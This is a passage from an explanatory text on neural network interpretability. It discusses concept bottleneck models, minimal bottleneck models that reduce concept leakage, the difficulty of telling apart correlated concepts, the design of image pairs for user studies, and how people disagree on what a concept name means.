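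An ordinary bottleneck model meets neither requirement in full. Its training ensures that $c_j$ can be predicted from $z_j$, but $z_j$ can also contain any amount of other information. *Minimal* concept bottleneck models, which the 2025 paper introduces, add a second part that predicts $z_j$ from $c_j$ alone. Anything in $z_j$ that doesn't come from the concept makes this prediction worse, so training discourages it. This targets leakage directly, but it probably can't fix perfect correlation. If every training scene with an icosphere also has a torus, a unit that detects the torus is perfectly predictable from the label "icosphere". The rules above refer to *changing* the other concepts because data in which concepts never vary separately can't show which of them the unit responds to.

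The condition also helps researchers choose better images for user studies. When people judge whether nine street scenes match the name "wheel", they are testing the unit on images where road and wheel go together. Testing the first rule requires pairs of images that share a wheel and differ in everything else. Any difference in the unit's response is then a failure, even if nobody who looks at the top examples would suspect one. An intervention on a unit is also much easier to interpret when the unit meets both rules, because if changing $z_j$ changes the output, the model is responding only to information about $c_j$.

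But the formula can't determine what $c_j$ is. Most of the people who described one of ACE's concepts called it a person, while others called it a face. A unit perfectly aligned with "face" would seem faulty to those who called it a person. Researchers therefore have to ask users what they mean by a name before testing whether a unit is aligned with it.
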